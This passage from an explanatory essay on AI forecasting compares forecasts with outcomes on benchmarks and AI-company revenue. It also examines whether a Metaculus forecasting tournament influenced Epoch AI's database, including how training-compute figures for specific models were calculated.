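| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
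| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks and somewhat too high on a third. They were too low on OSWorld and were off by 20 points on Cybench. Some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, since evidence of hacking ability could bring scrutiny.

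Survey participants' largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many participants also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew about 4.8-fold. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue, and noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom.

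The revenue result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's practical effects always lag behind its test scores. Revenue is also a more direct measure of demand for AI than Alphabet's share price. But the survey can't show whether Metaculus forecasters had improved, because its respondents were different people, most of whom followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. Prieto had suggested in 2023 that forecasters might correct for their earlier caution about benchmarks, and reported having already done so.

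## How far did this work shape Epoch AI's data collection?

Besiroglu's questions and the tournament probably had little direct effect on the data Epoch AI later collected. Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos started the database, and Besiroglu joined them later. Searches have found no statement by Besiroglu, Sevilla or Epoch AI that the Metaculus work inspired it. The case for influence is mostly that Besiroglu worked on both projects and that they measured similar things.

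### Who started the database

Henshall's (2024) Time magazine profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, traces the project to Sevilla's PhD in Aberdeen, which began in 2020. Sevilla was surprised to find nobody systematically analysing trends in machine learning. Sevilla and Villalobos began going through hundreds of papers in their spare time, recording how much data and computing power had gone into important models. Sevilla then paused the PhD and called for volunteers, who became the first Epoch AI team.

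Sevilla made an early request for help in *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, written when the dataset had just over 100 entries. He and Villalobos had started with parameters because these were easy to estimate, but they also wanted to understand training compute, dataset size and the compute needed to run a finished model. In June 2021 they published *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which covered 139 systems, with Juan Felipe Cerón but not Besiroglu as a co-author.

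| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Besiroglu announces the tournament |
| April 2021 | The tournament's last round closes |
| June 2021 | Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón publish their parameter data |
| January 2022 | Besiroglu and four colleagues write guidelines for estimating training compute |
| February 2022 | The group publishes its paper on compute trends |
| March 2022 | Besiroglu projects those trends forward |
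| April 2022 | The group decides to form an organisation |
| June 2022 | Epoch AI launches with seven founding members |
| October 2023 | Epoch AI releases an expanded database of over 700 models |

Besiroglu therefore seems to have joined between June 2021 and January 2022, when the data collection was already under way. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., February 2022) lists Besiroglu fourth of six authors. Its suggested citation for the dataset lists Sevilla and Villalobos first and Besiroglu eighth of nine. The order of names is only a rough guide to who did what, but it fits the other accounts of the project's origin.

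Besiroglu's clearest contributions were to the methods and analysis. Epoch AI's later instructions for estimating compute draw on the January 2022 guidelines. When Epoch AI launched in June, Sevilla became director and Besiroglu associate director.

Besiroglu had an obvious opportunity to use the tournament's results in the March 2022 post *Projecting compute trends*, which estimated the compute of the largest training runs up to 2080. The post assumed that compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while, then slow to doubling roughly every 20 months, in line with the historical improvement in chips. Besiroglu considered three scenarios, with the fast trend lasting about 8, 12 or 18 more years, and gave them weights of 75%, 20% and 5%.

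The post relied on the new dataset, Ryan Carey's 2018 analysis of how long the fast trend could last, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform society. Metaculus already had crowd forecasts of the largest training run, but Besiroglu did not use them. If the tournament's forecasts had been an important input to the group's research, they would probably have appeared in the post.

The projection for 2025 was also low. Its median was 7.9 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. By September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known model, xAI's Grok 4, had used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about six times the median. The post described its numbers as "projections, not predictions" and stated that they were not an overall best guess, so this should not count as a failed forecast by Besiroglu.

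### Other explanations for the similarities

The most important precedent for the database was *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis of 15 AI systems. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues used its methods to estimate compute when a developer had not published a figure, and compared their results with its findings in detail. Using data on 123 systems, they found a longer doubling time of about six months from 2010 to 2022.

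The team also had personal contact with OpenAI's researchers. The paper's acknowledgments include Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis, and Girish Sastry, who helped extend it to older systems. Sastry had also advised Sevilla and Villalobos on their first parameter dataset. The paper does not mention Metaculus in its acknowledgments or its survey of related work.

The forecasters who worked on the AI subdomain's compute questions in 2019 took their counting method from the same OpenAI analysis. So the questions and the database would look alike even if nobody at Epoch AI had read the questions.

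A shared funder may also explain some of the overlap. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's forecasts and funded Sevilla's work on the compute paper. It was already interested in measuring AI progress before either project produced results.

The subjects also differ more than one would expect if the tournament had been the model. Seventeen of its 69 resolved questions were about numbers of research papers, as was Besiroglu's best-known question from 2019. The databases that Epoch AI describes in *Making sense of AI* cover chips, training compute, investment, clusters of graphics chips and data centres, but not paper counts. None of the 69 questions was about parameters, the subject Sevilla and Villalobos started with.

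There is some evidence on the other side. The reply to Andy Jones shows that Besiroglu was comparing the compute of new models with GPT-3's in April 2021, and he probably brought that interest to Sevilla's group. Marius Hobbhahn, another founding member, also took an interest in the forecasts and assessed their accuracy in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022), an essay for Metaculus. But the essay appeared in April 2022, two months after the compute paper, so it can't explain why the group began collecting data.

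The most direct link is in the database's acknowledgments. Owen and Rahman, who wrote its documentation, thank the creators of the "Metaculus 2022 AI Forecasting Database", one of 11 sources where Epoch AI found models to include. An early-2024 version of the documentation, *Epoch Database Guide*, has an almost identical list without Metaculus, so Epoch AI seems to have added this source, or at least the credit for it, when the database was already about three years old. The source's name also suggests that it dates from after the tournament. The acknowledgment is good evidence that Epoch AI used something from Metaculus, but not that Besiroglu's questions determined what Epoch AI measured.

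### How the measures differ

| Subject | What the questions asked for | What Epoch AI collects |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest run by a given date, in petaflop/s-days | Estimates for individual models, in FLOP |
| Graphics chips | Graphics benchmark points per dollar | Chip specifications and prices, from which to work out operations per dollar |
| Benchmarks | The best published score on a given date | Scores of many models, including from its own tests |

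A question about the largest training run needs only one number, but Epoch AI needs data on many models, including ones that set no record, to estimate a trend. Sevilla and colleagues warned against fitting trends only to record-setting models, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the result. They recorded only the compute used in the final training run, since developers often don't report their earlier experiments. The 2019 forecasters had made a similar choice, and neither group adjusted for numerical precision.

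The tournament measured graphics chips using G3D Mark, a score for how well a card draws 3D graphics, while the March 2022 projection used operations per dollar. The second measure is more relevant to training AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The projection included scenarios in which the cost of a computation fell tenfold in 4, 7 or 12 years.

A trend over several years is also less sensitive to a temporary rise in prices, which had ruined the tournament's forecasts for graphics cards. Sevilla and colleagues treated the same graphics card shortage as one possible reason why the largest training runs had grown more slowly since 2016. They cited a survey in which German and Austrian shops were charging up to three times the recommended price in 2021.

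The original database recorded what had gone into each model, such as its compute and parameters, but not its benchmark scores, though a new best result on a recognised benchmark was one way for a model to qualify. By early 2024 Epoch AI had a separate table of benchmark results. It now also tests new models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on researchers submitting results, and it has created its own benchmark, FrontierMath.

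### Where did the compute results come from?

The tournament's results for the largest training run, in January 2022 and February 2023, convert from petaflop/s-days to FLOP as follows:

- 13,542 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ = 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 31,713 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ = 2.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The January 2022 figure almost certainly refers to Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. A reader in the forum discussion *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer* estimated its compute from details Nvidia had published. The model trained on 2,240 chips, each doing 126 trillion operations a second, and processed about 68,919 batches of text at 60.1 seconds per batch. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the reader converted to 13,542 petaflop/s-days.

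The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the last digits depend on rounding, and the answer without rounding would be about 13,531. Metaculus may have copied the reader's result or converted a figure of 1.17 × 10²⁴ from elsewhere, possibly an early version of Sevilla's dataset.

The figure does not match Epoch AI's current data. *Training cluster size* puts the model at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 9,950 petaflop/s-days. This agrees with the other common way of estimating compute, which counts operations instead of chip time. The database guide gives the formula:

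compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 is for one multiplication and one addition per connection. The 3 is for running the model and then working out how to adjust it, which takes about twice as many operations as running it. For a model of this type, the number of connections is roughly the number of parameters, and each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an example. With 530 billion parameters and 271 billion tokens, one pass through the data takes 6 × 530 × 10⁹ × 271 × 10⁹ = 8.6 × 10²³ operations.

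The estimate from chip time is 36% higher. One possible reason is that chips often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, and Nvidia's speed figure may include this extra work. The choice of method affects how accurate the forecasters appear. Their median was 20% above the official result but would have been 63% above a result of 9,950. Both results are within the middle half of the forecast.

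The February 2023 result probably refers to Minerva, a mathematics model that Google built in 2022 by further training its PaLM model. PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a total of 2.74 × 10²⁴ for Minerva is plausible. The match is less certain because no published source for the 31,713 figure has turned up.

A stored copy of the Metaculus page from October 2024 gives the January 2022 result as 321,000 petaflop/s-days, but one from December gives 13,500. The lower figure is right. The higher one equals 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the usual estimate for GPT-4, which did not come out until 2023. Both copies also show the same positive score for the crowd, meaning that its forecast beat a flat guess. A positive score would be very unlikely if the result had been 321,000, which is more than eight times the crowd's 75th percentile. The higher figure was probably a data error that Metaculus later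 corrected.

Even if both results came from Sevilla's dataset, that would only show that Metaculus used the data to resolve its questions. Metaculus opened the question in January 2021, about a year before the group published its compute data, but the timing is not evidence that the question prompted the research.

### Forecasting questions that use Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI's database has grown from 123 models in the 2022 paper to more than 3,500, according to its *AI models* page. Epoch AI aims to include most models that were state of the art when they came out, have over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or were otherwise historically important. Besiroglu reportedly left Epoch AI in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, though searches have found no first-hand announcement.

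At least one forecasting site now depends on these data. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters predict whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will use the developer's own statement or, if there isn't one, wait for Epoch AI's estimate.

These rules settle how to handle late or missing compute figures, which the 2019 forecasters had left open. They also give Epoch AI's methods a great deal of influence over the answer. The organisers will accept an estimate even if Epoch AI labels it "speculative". The two methods differed by 36% for Megatron-Turing NLG, so whether a model close to the threshold counts could depend on how Epoch AI estimated its compute.
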